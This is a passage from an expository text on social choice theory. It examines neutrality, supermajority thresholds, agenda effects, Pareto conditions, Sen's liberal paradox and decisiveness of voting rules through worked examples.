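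This is a good argument from simplicity, but it has little to do with treating alternatives equally. Someone who accepts Sen's condition only because it sounds impartial has also accepted independence, a much more controversial condition. Gammie's proof that only majority rule meets Sen's version of May's conditions explicitly relies on independence.

### Non-imposition

Neutrality also differs from non-imposition, which requires that every feasible alternative be the sole winner under some profile. If a community keeps a sacred law however people vote, its rule violates non-imposition. A rule that requires a two-thirds vote to replace the status quo satisfies non-imposition, since enough votes can overturn the status quo, but it is not neutral. The constant rule is neutral but violates non-imposition, because it never selects a sole winner when two or more alternatives are feasible.

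However, if a neutral rule chooses a sole winner from A under at least one profile, it satisfies non-imposition for A. Swapping the names of the winner and any other member of A produces a profile under which that other member wins.

### Thresholds, verdicts and agendas

Suppose x is a proposal and y is the status quo. Under Hansen's two-thirds rule, x passes if it gets more than twice as many votes as y, ties if it gets exactly twice as many, and otherwise fails. If five of nine voters support x and four support y, the status quo remains. If all nine voters switch sides, x has four votes and the status quo still remains, but duality would require x to pass.

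The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a slightly different rule, which sets the threshold for x at two-thirds of all voters, including those who abstain. With five votes for x, two against and three abstentions, x passes under Hansen's rule but fails under this one, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Neither rule has to favour an alternative by name. A rule protecting the status quo would pass the test if its input also recorded which alternative was in force, and a renaming changed that record too. Przeworski (2009), in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, points out that a threshold could instead protect a particular policy whether or not it was in force. For example, a constitution could extend intellectual property rights unless two-thirds of voters objected. Przeworski knows of no such rules in practice.

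A two-thirds rule can also be neutral. Dasgupta and Maskin's version chooses between two alternatives only if one of them has at least two-thirds of the vote, and otherwise returns both. Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, argue that the usual complaint of conservative bias therefore applies only to asymmetrical thresholds. However, a symmetrical rule often produces no decision, and they suggest that courts might settle some of the open cases. If nobody settles them, the existing arrangement usually continues by default, so the rule can still favour the status quo in practice.

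#### The presumption of innocence

Criminal juries offer a clearer case for partiality. Suppose a jury of fifteen convicts if at least ten jurors vote guilty and otherwise acquits. Nine votes are then enough to acquit but not to convict. Scotland replaced a simple majority with this ten-vote threshold for convictions on 1 January 2026, as the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) announced. The same reform left only two verdicts, guilty and not guilty.

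The usual justification is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote, and each juror independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Each vote for guilty then multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, and each vote for acquittal divides them by 1.5. The odds are about 3.4 to 1 after a vote of nine to six for guilty, and about 7.6 to 1 after ten to five. If a wrongful conviction is five times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury should convict only when the odds exceed 5 to 1, which requires ten votes. If the two errors are equally bad, eight votes are enough and the neutral rule is best. Real jurors hear the same evidence and influence one another, so these numbers overstate the evidence each vote provides, but the reason for unequal treatment does not depend on them.

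#### Order of voting and second chambers

A rule can also favour an alternative because of its place on the agenda. Suppose a committee always votes first between a and b and then between the winner and c, as in the amendment procedure used by some legislatures. In the Condorcet cycle with ballots abc, bca and cab, a defeats b and then c defeats a. If a is renamed b, b is renamed c and c is renamed a, neutrality requires a to win, since a is the new name of the winner. But the renaming produces the same three ballots, so c wins again. With these ballots, whichever alternative enters last wins. This advantage disappears when there is a Condorcet winner, such as b in the seven-voter profile, because a Condorcet winner wins from any position.

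Second chambers have a similar effect to thresholds. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators support a bill, and the legislature has two houses of fifty that must both approve it. If 36 of the supporters sit in one house and 24 in the other, the bill fails in the second house by 24 votes to 26. Przeworski shows that if the houses are equal in size and one contains a share p of the supporters, where p is at least half, the bill needs the support of more than 1/(4(1 − p)) of all legislators. Here p is 0.6, so the bill needs more than 62.5 per cent. This arrangement also violates anonymity, since the bill would pass if two supporters in the first house swapped ballots with two opponents in the second.

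Such devices are common. By Przeworski's count, about 80 per cent of representative institutions at the end of the twentieth century had either a divided legislature or someone outside it who could block legislation.

### The case for equal treatment

Most alternatives are not people, so they have no interests that a rule could harm. Candidates for office are an exception, because each can claim a right to a fair contest. Dasgupta and Maskin find neutrality hard to dispute in elections, but they are less sure about it for constitutional amendments, where a group might want to give the status quo special protection.

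For laws and policies, the case for neutrality has to be based on how voters are treated. If the group's only reason for choosing x over y is that its members prefer x, then favouring y means favouring the people who prefer y. Under Hansen's two-thirds rule, each vote for the status quo offsets two votes for change. The rule is still anonymous, because anyone who switches sides gains or loses the double weight. But this does little to help a tenant who wants to change a rent law that favours landlords, because the tenant could get the double weight only by voting against the change.

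Przeworski adds an argument from autonomy, which here means the proportion of the group that likes the decision. Simple majority maximises this proportion when there are two alternatives. If 60 of 100 voters want a change and a two-thirds rule blocks it, only 40 get the decision they like.

These arguments assume that votes are the only relevant reason for choosing one alternative over another. Defenders of unequal thresholds deny this. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that a violation of neutrality shows only that a rule favours one option, and that this needs a justification but often has one. A person who tends to overeat, for instance, may sensibly make it harder to decide to eat than to decide not to. This general point is correct, so the dispute is about which justifications succeed and whether actual thresholds fit them.

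### Entrenched rights

A constitution may protect freedom of speech or property from ordinary majorities on the grounds that some choices should not depend on how many people favour them. Sen's liberal paradox shows that protecting individual rights can even conflict with following unanimous preferences. Przeworski accepts that rights may justify exceptions to neutrality, but objects that supermajority rules protect whatever laws are in force, including those that violate rights. If the law denies a group the vote, a two-thirds threshold makes it harder to extend the vote to them.

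The threshold also helps only some minorities. It changes the result only when supporters of the status quo make up more than a third of the voters but less than half. A smaller minority cannot block a change, and a minority that needs a change is worse off than under simple majority. Among 100 voters, a group of ten seeking a reform must persuade 41 others under simple majority and 57 under a two-thirds rule. Przeworski concludes that the propertied are the minority with most to fear from majority rule, not women, Black people or Native Americans.

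He cites research by the political scientist Anthony McGann suggesting that countries with one chamber, no outside veto and no constitutional review, such as Sweden, are no more prone to violating rights than other countries. This is weak evidence that thresholds are useless everywhere, since a country where rights are secure for other reasons has less need of thresholds. But the objection to protecting every status quo in order to protect a few rights does not depend on this evidence.

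Przeworski would prefer explicit rules stating which criteria should decide which issues. One could also remove from the feasible set any options that violate rights and treat the remaining ones equally. F would then be neutral, but whoever decides what is feasible would have to be partial.

### Reversibility and the costs of change

Law & Liberty defends a high threshold for constitutional provisions because they are meant to last and are difficult to repeal. A bad provision may survive for generations, unlike a bad statute, which the next majority can undo, so it seems reasonable to examine provisions more carefully before adopting them. But they are difficult to repeal partly because repeal requires a supermajority. If a simple majority could repeal them, there would be less reason to require more than a simple majority to adopt them.

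The argument is stronger when a decision is physically hard to reverse. A town that keeps an old theatre can still demolish it next year, but it cannot undo a demolition, so a higher threshold for demolition preserves the chance to correct a mistake. Inaction can also be irreversible, as when the theatre will collapse unless the town pays for repairs. In that case, the argument from reversibility justifies a lower threshold for the repairs, while a rule that protects the status quo would raise it.

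Change can also be harmful even if it is reversible, because people make plans assuming the law will stay much as it is. Posner's review of Schwartzberg's book on supermajority rules, *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, notes that Schwartzberg accepts this reason for some bias towards the status quo. But people who would be harmed by a disruption can already vote against it, and a supermajority threshold then counts that harm a second time.

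Voting on one change at a time does overlook the waste of going round in circles. In the Condorcet cycle with a in force, successive majorities would replace a with c, c with b, and b with a, so the group would go through three changes and end up where it started. With three alternatives, a threshold of more than two-thirds prevents this, whatever the ballots. To complete the cycle, each of the three changes would need the support of more than two-thirds of the voters. The average voter would then have to support more than two of the changes, but nobody with a strict ranking can do so. With four alternatives, the threshold must be more than three-quarters. These thresholds would protect b or c just as strongly as a if either had been in force first.

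Schwartzberg proposes requiring majority votes at two separate times, followed by ratification, for constitutional amendments. Posner objects that this uses majority rule to favour the status quo. He is right that it is not neutral, because the status quo remains if a majority supports the amendment at only one of the two votes. But the delay departs much less from neutrality than a two-thirds rule does, because it gives people time to reconsider without letting 40 per cent of them block the other 60 per cent indefinitely. It would not stop the group from cycling among the alternatives, though, since all three majorities would still exist at the second vote.

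## Unanimity: following the voters where they agree

The constant rule is anonymous and neutral, although it ignores the ballots. Unanimity conditions exclude it by requiring a rule to follow the voters at least when they all agree. Voters may all agree that one alternative is the best available, or only that it is better than some other alternative. A rule that respects the first kind of agreement can still ignore the second.

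### From non-imposition to strong Pareto

Each of these conditions implies the one before it.

- Non-imposition: every feasible alternative can be the sole winner.
- Unanimous-winner condition, called simply unanimity above: an alternative that every voter ranks first in A wins alone.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y and x is feasible, F does not choose y.
- Strong Pareto: if at least one voter prefers x to y, no voter prefers y to x, and x is feasible, F does not choose y.

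The Pareto conditions take their name from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. When every voter prefers x to y, x dominates y.

The unanimous-winner condition implies non-imposition because x wins alone whenever every voter ranks it first. The converse is false. Under the rule that chooses the alternative with the most last places, any alternative can win, but not when every voter ranks it first. Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* describes the Pareto condition as "slightly stronger" than non-imposition, which understates the difference.

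Weak Pareto implies the unanimous-winner condition. If every voter ranks x first in A, then x dominates every other member of A, so F cannot choose any of them. F must choose at least one member of A, so it chooses only x.

The converse needs an extra assumption, that an alternative chosen from a set is also chosen from every subset containing it. Suppose F meets this assumption and the unanimous-winner condition, but chooses y from a set containing an alternative x that dominates y. By the assumption, F also chooses y from the pair of x and y. But every voter ranks x first in that pair, so F must choose only x, which is a contradiction.

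The assumption is demanding. Plurality violates it in the seven-voter example, where a wins only the three-way race. Plurality still satisfies weak Pareto, because if every voter prefers x to y, nobody ranks y first. Borda's rule also satisfies weak Pareto, because x then earns more points than y on every ballot.

The weak and strong Pareto conditions differ only if voters can be indifferent. Suppose a dictator ranks x and y joint first, while everyone else prefers x to y. A rule that chooses all of the dictator's favourites then chooses both, which violates strong Pareto. The rule still satisfies weak Pareto, which excludes y only if the dictator also prefers x.

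Pareto indifference separately requires that if every voter is indifferent between two feasible alternatives, F chooses both or neither. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, counts it as part of the strong Pareto principle. The constant rule satisfies Pareto indifference, so this condition alone does not make a rule follow anybody's preferences. It also rules out decisiveness if voters may be indifferent, because when only x and y are feasible and every voter is indifferent between them, F must choose both.

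The phrase "no voter prefers y to x" can lead the principle to exclude every alternative if voters cannot compare some of them. Suppose three friends are choosing between holidays a, b and c. Ann prefers a to b but cannot compare c with either. Ben prefers b to c but cannot compare a with either, and Cal prefers c to a but cannot compare b with either. Nobody prefers b to a, so Ann's preference excludes b. Similarly, Ben's excludes c and Cal's excludes a, so no holiday is left. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, notes that many well-known authors use this wording, and recommends requiring instead that x be at least as good as y for everyone else. None of the three exclusions then applies. The two wordings are equivalent for the complete rankings that F takes as input.

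### Electing an alternative that everyone likes less

The rule that chooses the alternative with the fewest last places violates even the unanimous-winner condition. If every voter submits abc, then c has all the last places and a and b have none, so the rule returns a tie between a and b although everyone ranks a first. With two voters, a wins alone if the ballots are abc and acb, but only ties with b if the voters agree completely and both submit abc.

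The same thing can happen under approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal 2010) gives an example in which three voters with the rankings abcd, cabd and dabc each vote for their top three. Candidates a and b tie with three votes each, although everyone prefers a to b. This happens partly because the ballots do not record that preference.

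#### The amendment procedure

The amendment procedure can also elect a dominated alternative. Suppose three voters have the rankings bdca, abdc and cabd. The agenda puts b against a, then the winner against c, then the winner of that vote against d.

| Vote | Result | Survivor |
|---|---|---|
| b against a | a wins 2–1 | a |
| a against c | c wins 2–1 | c |
| c against d | d wins 2–1 | d |

The winner is d, although all three voters prefer b to d. The procedure never compares the two, because b loses to a in the first vote. The procedure still satisfies the unanimous-winner condition, since an alternative that everyone ranks first wins every vote it enters.

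Fishburn examined this problem and four others in *Paradoxes of Voting* (1974). Felsenthal notes that it requires a cycle of majorities. Suppose the number of voters is odd and y wins although everyone prefers x to y. Then x lost to some alternative, which lost to another, and so on until y won. The unanimous preference for x over y completes the cycle.

The problem also requires at least four alternatives. With only three, x would have to lose to z and z to y. But every voter in the majority that prefers z to x also prefers x to y, and therefore prefers z to y. So z could not lose to y.

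With three voters and four alternatives, the problem is rare. For d to win as it did above, a must beat b, c must beat a, and d must beat c, each with at least two votes, which takes at least six votes in total. No voter can support all three results while preferring b to d, so each must support exactly two, and this determines the three ballots. The voters can cast them in six ways, and swapping a and b gives six more profiles in which d wins despite being dominated. For any agenda, that makes 12 of the 13,824 possible profiles, or one in 1,152. Fishburn also generated rankings at random and concluded that the more extreme forms of such paradoxes are exceedingly unlikely in practice.

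With these ballots, d wins under only one of the twelve possible agendas, but a chair who wants d and knows the voters' preferences can choose that one. The voters can protect themselves if they also know one another's preferences. The voter with the ballot cabd can foresee that c would lose to d and so vote for a against c. Then a wins that vote and beats d by two to one.

The thirteen-voter election in which Borda's rule chose a has a similar problem. Brams and Fishburn show that if voters first choose between a and c, then between the winner and b, and then between that winner and x, they elect x, although everyone prefers a to x. If all thirteen anticipate the later votes when casting the earlier ones, c wins.

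According to Apesteguia et al. (2014), the legislatures of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland use the amendment procedure. Most other European parliaments use the successive procedure, which votes on one alternative at a time until a majority accepts one. The successive procedure can also elect a dominated alternative. Suppose the ballots are abdc, cabd and dabc, the agenda is a, c, b, d, and members accept an alternative only if they prefer it to all those still to come. They reject a, then reject c, and then accept b, each time by two to one, although everyone prefers a to b. The majority preferences contain no cycle here, and a majority prefers a to each of the other alternatives.

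Felsenthal would disqualify any procedure that can elect a dominated candidate, however rarely it does so. This standard excludes three of the 17 procedures he compares, including approval voting and the amendment procedure. It seems too strict for a legislature, which can vote again. In the first example, a final motion to replace d with b would pass unanimously. Removing d before the first vote would work less well, because c would then win, and two of the three voters prefer d to c.

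### Sen's liberal paradox

In these examples, it seems to be a mistake to ignore a unanimous preference. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from a familiar complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your own home, for example, it should not matter that most people would rather you had white ones. Sen showed that following unanimous preferences can conflict with this kind of liberty too. His theorem has three premises.

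- Unrestricted domain: F must work for every profile.
- Weak Pareto: F never chooses a dominated alternative.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a pair of alternatives that is theirs to decide. If such a person prefers one of the pair and it is feasible, F does not choose the other.

In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it (P), Lewd reads it (L), or nobody does (O). Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than expose Lewd to it, so Prude's ranking is O, P, L. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy Prude having to read it even more, so Lewd's ranking is P, L, O.

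Prude decides whether Prude reads the book or nobody does, and Lewd decides whether Lewd reads it or nobody does. The three premises then rule out every option.

| Option | Reason for excluding it |
|---|---|
| P: Prude reads | Prude has the right to decide between P and O, and prefers O |
| O: nobody reads | Lewd has the right to decide between L and O, and prefers L |
| L: Lewd reads | Both prefer P to L, so weak Pareto excludes L |

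F must choose something, so no choice function satisfies all three premises. The theorem holds even with weaker rights. Lecture slides that share Sen's title, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), give a version in which each person's right works in only one direction. Prude needs only a right not to read the book, and Lewd needs only a right to read it.

The two pairs need not have an alternative in common either. Suppose one person may decide between w and x and another between y and z. If the first ranks the four alternatives z, w, x, y and the second ranks them x, y, z, w, their rights exclude x and z. Both prefer z to w and x to y, so weak Pareto excludes w and y.

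The problem does not depend on Sen's conception of freedom either. On Philip Pettit's republican account, people are free if nobody has arbitrary power over them. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, formalises this account and derives a version of the same paradox.

Minimal liberalism is also incompatible with neutrality. If F is neutral and Prude has the final say between O and P, then renaming the alternatives gives Prude the final say between every pair, which makes Prude a dictator and leaves Lewd with no rights. Sen's theorem therefore shows that a group that exempts private matters from neutrality may have to exempt them from weak Pareto as well, not that the four conditions on F conflict with one another.

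#### Waivable rights

If both insist on their rights, Lewd reads the book, but both would prefer Prude to read it. They could therefore agree that Prude will read it and Lewd will give up the chance to. If rights can be waived, they do not exclude P in this case. A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) goes further, calling P their joint first preference and concluding that the Pareto principle requires it. But Prude's first preference is O, and weak Pareto only excludes L.

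The deal would be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, and making sure Prude reads it would take the kind of supervision that liberals object to. If they make no deal, their rights lead to L and the conflict with weak Pareto remains. Waiving rights is a good answer when people can easily make binding agreements, as neighbours might about the colour of a shared fence.

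#### Ignoring preferences about other people's lives

Another reply restricts weak Pareto to preferences about one's own affairs. Both people prefer P to L, but only because of what the other would read. If each cared only about their own reading, both would prefer L to P, Prude to avoid the book and Lewd to read it, and no condition would then rule out L.

This removes the contradiction, but a ballot does not show why a voter prefers P to L, so F would need more information than rankings. Also, preferences about other people's lives are not always meddlesome. Someone who wants a friend to stop gambling may have a better reason than someone who wants a quieter street. A related proposal, drawing on John Stuart Mill, applies the Pareto principle to the choice of a general code of rights and to what people choose within that code. Prude and Lewd might both prefer a code that lets people choose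 their own books, even though each dislikes one of its results.

#### Rights as moves in a game

Other critics, including the philosophers Robert Nozick and Peter Gärdenfors, think Sen misdescribes rights. They hold that a right gives a person a set of permitted actions, rather than making society rank one outcome above another. The outcome then depends on what everyone does. A description of the actions open to each person and the outcomes they jointly produce is called a game form.

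Suppose the first person to have the book may read it or pass it on, and the second may read it or throw it away. If Prude has it first, passing it on would lead Lewd to read it. Prude prefers P to L, so Prude reads it, and both avoid the dominated outcome L without a contract. If Lewd has it first, passing it on would lead Prude to throw it away. Lewd prefers L to O, so Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred P.

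Game forms describe rights more naturally, since we usually think Prude is free if nobody forces Prude to read, whatever Prude then decides. But game forms do not guarantee an undominated outcome. Anyone who accepts L when Lewd has the book first gives up weak Pareto in that case.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Sen's paradox sets unanimous preferences against something else of value. Mongin, in an essay written in 1997 and first published in 2015, questions whether unanimous preferences always have value. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens expect it to bring in so much trade that their backward way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The others expect only a little extra convenience, and would hate to lose their way of life. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" because the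 two groups disagree about both what the bridge will do and what would be good.

He argues that an observer deciding what is best for the country needs a reason to favour the bridge. A bare preference is not a reason, since it may be only a taste, so the observer has to rely on the citizens' reasons, and these conflict. Their unanimity therefore does not commit the observer either to building the bridge or to not building it, even if everyone in the example is rational.

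The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates the idea with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. Suppose North and South must choose between war and a settlement. For each side, victory is worth 10, defeat −15 and a settlement 0, and each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each expects war to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. Both prefer war, so weak Pareto excludes the settlement.

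Let p be North's actual chance of winning. War is worth 10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15 to North and 10(1 − p) − 15p = 10 − 25p to South. North should want war only if p is greater than 0.6, and South only if it is less than 0.4. No value of p gives both sides reason to want war, and the two expected values always add up to −5. An observer who gives both sides equal weight and uses a single set of probabilities will therefore always favour the settlement. More generally, Mongin had proved that if people's beliefs and values differ enough, an observer who maximises expected utility and satisfies weak Pareto must adopt either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities.

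This is a strong objection to using weak Pareto to judge what is best for people, but it is less damaging to weak Pareto as a condition on voting rules. F depends only on the ballots, which can be the same whether both sides are overconfident or have a good reason to fight. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that citizens' unanimous decisions should be carried out, and does not think spurious unanimity refutes the latter.

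#### When people agree about the facts

One remedy is to follow unanimous preferences only when people also agree about which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. Mongin rejects this too, because even unanimous beliefs can mislead. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd.

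Someone who has drawn a white ball will say that the number of white balls is odd, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the other person's was black. Someone who has drawn a black ball will say even. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is two, which is even. Their unanimous judgement is wrong although both reasoned correctly. If they hear each other's answers, both will change their minds, and the observer can then accept what they say. This is a reason to let voters exchange information before they vote.

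Another group of economists, the ex post school, accepts the Pareto principle only for outcomes, or for choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critics reply that outcomes are never final. The result of building a bridge, for example, has further uncertain results, and people can disagree about their probabilities too.

Mongin thinks spurious unanimity can occur even without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. Cynics welcome only the first effect and sentimentalists only the second, but each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Mongin argues that the observer still has no reason to follow them, because their reasons are opposed.

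This version of the argument is much less convincing. North and South cannot both be right about who will win the war, so at least one of them will regret the decision. But neither the cynics nor the sentimentalists are mistaken about anything, and each group gets a result it prefers on balance. Many compromises work this way. Two parties may support the same budget because one wants the tax cut and the other wants the new hospitals, and their disagreement about which part is good is no reason to reject it.

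## Decisiveness: reaching a single choice

Unlike the unanimity conditions, which apply only where voters agree, decisiveness applies to every profile. Writers on voting also use "decisive" for three other properties, and a rule can have one of the four without the rest.

### Four meanings of "decisive"

The weakest of the four requires that a rule always return something. Every choice function does this by definition, but some plausible voting instructions do not, so they do not define a choice function.

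In the second sense, a decisive rule returns exactly one alternative for every feasible set and every profile. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses "decisive" this way, and the word always has this meaning below unless qualified.

The third sense is May's, which counts a tie as a single outcome. Hansen gives an example of a rule it excludes, a version of majority rule that adopts both alternatives when the vote is tied. That rule returns two values, 1 and −1, where ordinary majority rule returns the single value 0. The two rules are nevertheless the same choice function, since both choose x and y together in a tie. May's condition therefore restricts how a rule records ties but still allows them.

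Finally, a coalition of voters is decisive if F never chooses y when x is feasible and all the coalition's members prefer x to y. When four people decide between two alternatives by majority, any three of them form a decisive coalition, but the rule still ties when they split two to two. Packel (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and Strongly Decisive Sets*, studied coalitions that prevail even if only some members prefer x to y, provided that none prefers y to x. A coalition can lose this power by gaining a member. Under the rule that chooses all of a dictator's favourites, the dictator alone has the power, but the dictator and a friend together do not. If x and y are both among the dictator's favourites and the friend prefers x, the rule still chooses both.

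### When majorities reject everything

Suppose a committee rejects an alternative whenever a majority prefers another feasible one, and chooses whatever remains. In a Condorcet cycle over three alternatives, the committee rejects all three, so nothing remains to choose and the rule does not define a choice function.

This differs from a tie because the votes need not be close. In *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) give an example with the following shares of the electorate.

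| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35% | a b c |
| 33% | b c a |
| 32% | c a b |

Here 67 per cent prefer a to b, 68 per cent prefer b to c, and 65 per cent prefer c to a. Each majority would be a landslide in a two-way race, and a recount would not overturn any of them.

When a rule would otherwise choose nothing, the usual fix is to return a larger set, commonly the Smith set. This is the smallest set whose members each beat every alternative outside it by a majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that alternative. In a three-way cycle it contains all three alternatives, so the result is a tie that still has to be broken. Dasgupta and Maskin pick a member of the set at random.

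The Smith set can also be too large. The amendment procedure elected d from the ballots bdca, abdc and cabd, although all three voters preferred b to d. On these ballots, a beats b, b beats d, d beats c, and c beats a by majority. This cycle puts all four alternatives in the Smith set, so a random choice from the set would select d one time in four.

Holliday and Pacuit propose a more selective repair in *Split Cycle* (2020). Their method disregards the smallest majority or majorities in each cycle, then chooses every alternative that no remaining majority rejects. In the percentage example, it disregards the 65 per cent who prefer c to a, which leaves a as the only choice. With the ballots bdca, abdc and cabd, it disregards every two-to-one majority but keeps the unanimous preference for b over d, which eliminates d and leaves a, b and c tied.

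### How often cycles and ties occur

Three voters ranking three alternatives can produce 6³ = 216 profiles. A cycle requires either the ballots abc, bca and cab or the ballots acb, cba and bac, and the voters can cast each set of ballots in six ways. So 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6 per cent, have no majority winner.

The proportion rises with the number of voters. If all rankings are equally likely and voters choose independently, it is about 6.9 per cent for five voters and approaches 8.8 per cent in a large electorate. To derive the last figure, compare a's results against b and against c. A voter who ranks a first or last, as four of the six rankings do, treats the two contests alike. A voter who ranks a second treats them in opposite ways. The correlation between a's two margins is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. In a large electorate the margins are approximately normally distributed, and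 two such variables with correlation r are both positive with probability

1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π,

which is about 0.304 when r = 1/3. Each of the three alternatives has this chance of winning both its contests, and no two can do so at once, so there is a majority winner with probability 0.912. With four alternatives, the chance of having no majority winner is about 17.5 per cent.

The assumption that all rankings are equally likely is convenient but unrealistic, because voters' opinions usually have some common structure. For three candidates to form a majority cycle, each must be ranked second by at least one voter, because any two of the three majorities must share a voter. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that polls for the 2002 French presidential election suggested that nearly everyone ranked Jean-Marie Le Pen either first or last among the three main candidates. If no voter ranks him second,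 these three candidates cannot form a cycle.

Ties between two alternatives become rarer as the electorate grows. If an even number n of voters each choose between x and y by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a tie is the number of ways to pick half the voters, divided by 2ⁿ. For 10 voters this is 252/1,024, or 24.6 per cent, and for 100 voters it is about 8 per cent. For large n the chance is roughly √(2/(πn)), so a million voters would tie about once in 1,250 elections.

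The 8 per cent chance of a tie among 100 voters assumes that each votes by tossing a fair coin. If each instead has a 60 per cent chance of supporting x, the chance of a tie drops to about 1 per cent. With a million voters, each with a 51 per cent chance of supporting x, a tie is practically impossible. Small committees therefore have good reason to plan for ties between two options, but a national electorate has more reason to plan for cycles.

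### Conditions that permit some ties

Most familiar rules, including Copeland's rule and minimax, are far from decisive. Copeland's rule chooses the alternatives with the most pairwise wins minus losses. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Minimax scores each alternative by the largest margin that any other alternative has over it, and chooses those with the lowest score.

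Bubboloni and Gori (2016) show in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* that Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and minimax are decisive only when there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters. For example, suppose two of five voters rank the alternatives abc and the other three rank them bca, cab and cba. Every alternative has five Borda points, and a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by three votes to two, so all three rules return a three-way tie. Under plurality, a and c tie with two first places each. An anonymous and neutral rule could still choose a single winner, because abc is the only ranking submitted twice, and renaming the alternatives in any way would change how many voters submitted each ranking.

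Since full decisiveness excludes so much, several authors have proposed weaker conditions that permit ties only in special circumstances.

#### Quasi-resoluteness

Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, call a profile uniquely weighted if no two ordered pairs of alternatives have the same margin. This also excludes a margin of zero, which would be the same in both directions. A rule is quasi-resolute if it chooses a single alternative in every uniquely weighted profile.

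Minimax meets this condition. If it chose both x and y, the largest margin over x would equal the largest margin over y, so two different pairs would have the same margin. Copeland's rule fails the condition because it depends only on who wins each contest, not on the margin. In the percentage example, the margins are 34, 36 and 30 points, which are all different, but each alternative has one win and one loss, so all three tie.

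Plurality and Borda's rule fail as well, as a different seven-voter profile shows.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a b c |
| 2 | b a c |
| 1 | b c a |
| 1 | c a b |

The margins are 1 for a over b, 3 for a over c and 5 for b over c, so Copeland's rule and minimax choose a. Plurality and the Borda count return a tie between a and b, which each have three first places and nine Borda points.

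These failures seem minor because they require an exact coincidence in the scores. Holliday and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition, which also permits a tie if two alternatives have the same Borda score or appear equally often in some position, either among all the alternatives or within any subset of them. Plurality and Borda's rule satisfy this condition, but Copeland's rule still fails it because the percentage example contains no such coincidence.

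#### Resolvability

The economist Nicolaus Tideman asked how easily one more voter could break a tie. A rule is resolvable if, whenever it returns a tie, adding a single ballot could make any one of the tied alternatives the sole winner. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, quotes Tideman's description: "every tie being within one vote of being broken". Because the condition compares elections with n and n + 1 voters, it applies to a family of choice functions, one for each size of electorate.

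Plurality and Borda's rule are resolvable, since a new ballot ranking a tied winner x first puts x one vote ahead under plurality and gives x more points than any other alternative under Borda. Copeland's rule is not resolvable. If the percentage example describes 100 voters, the smallest margin is 30, so the three-way tie would remain after any 29 additional ballots.

Holliday counts minimax as resolvable when ballots may contain ties but not when they must be strict. Suppose the ballots are dabc, bcad and cabd. Alternatives a, b and c form a cycle, and d loses to each of them, always by two votes to one. Each alternative's worst defeat is by a margin of 1, so minimax returns all four. A new ballot abcd would make a the sole winner. To make d the sole winner, a new voter must rank it first, which evens its contests at two to two. But if the ballot must be strict, whichever of a, b and c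 comes next also draws level with the alternative that had beaten it, so minimax returns both it and d. If the voter could rank d first and the other three equal, d would win alone.

This is hardly an objection to minimax, since d loses every pairwise contest and should arguably not have been among the winners at all. *Split Cycle* questions the condition more generally, finding no justification for requiring that a single voter always be enough. Holliday considers versions that allow any fixed number of new voters. In *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024), he also uses a weaker version, in which one new ballot must be able to produce a sole winner, but not necessarily each of the tied alternatives. Minimax meets this requirement in the example, since adding the ballot abcd makes a the sole winner.

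#### Generic decisiveness

Dasgupta and Maskin want to disregard ties that almost never happen. They assume an electorate so large that only the shares of voters with each ranking matter. For each pair of alternatives x and y, they consider the ratio of the share of voters who prefer x to y to the share who prefer y to x. In their 2008 paper on majority rule, a rule is generically decisive if there is a finite list of exceptional ratios such that the rule chooses a single alternative whenever no pair's ratio is on the list. For majority rule between two alternatives, the list needs only the ratio 1, an even split.

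Dasgupta and Maskin state that plurality and Borda's rule satisfy this condition for all possible rankings. With three alternatives, they give the list as 1 for plurality and as 1/2, 1 and 2 for Borda's rule. This is a mistake. Suppose that, of fifteen voters, four rank the alternatives abc, four bca, four cab, and one each acb, cba and bac. Every alternative is first on five ballots, second on five and last on five, so both rules return a three-way tie. But every pair splits nine to six, and the resulting ratios, 3/2 and 2/3, are on neither list.

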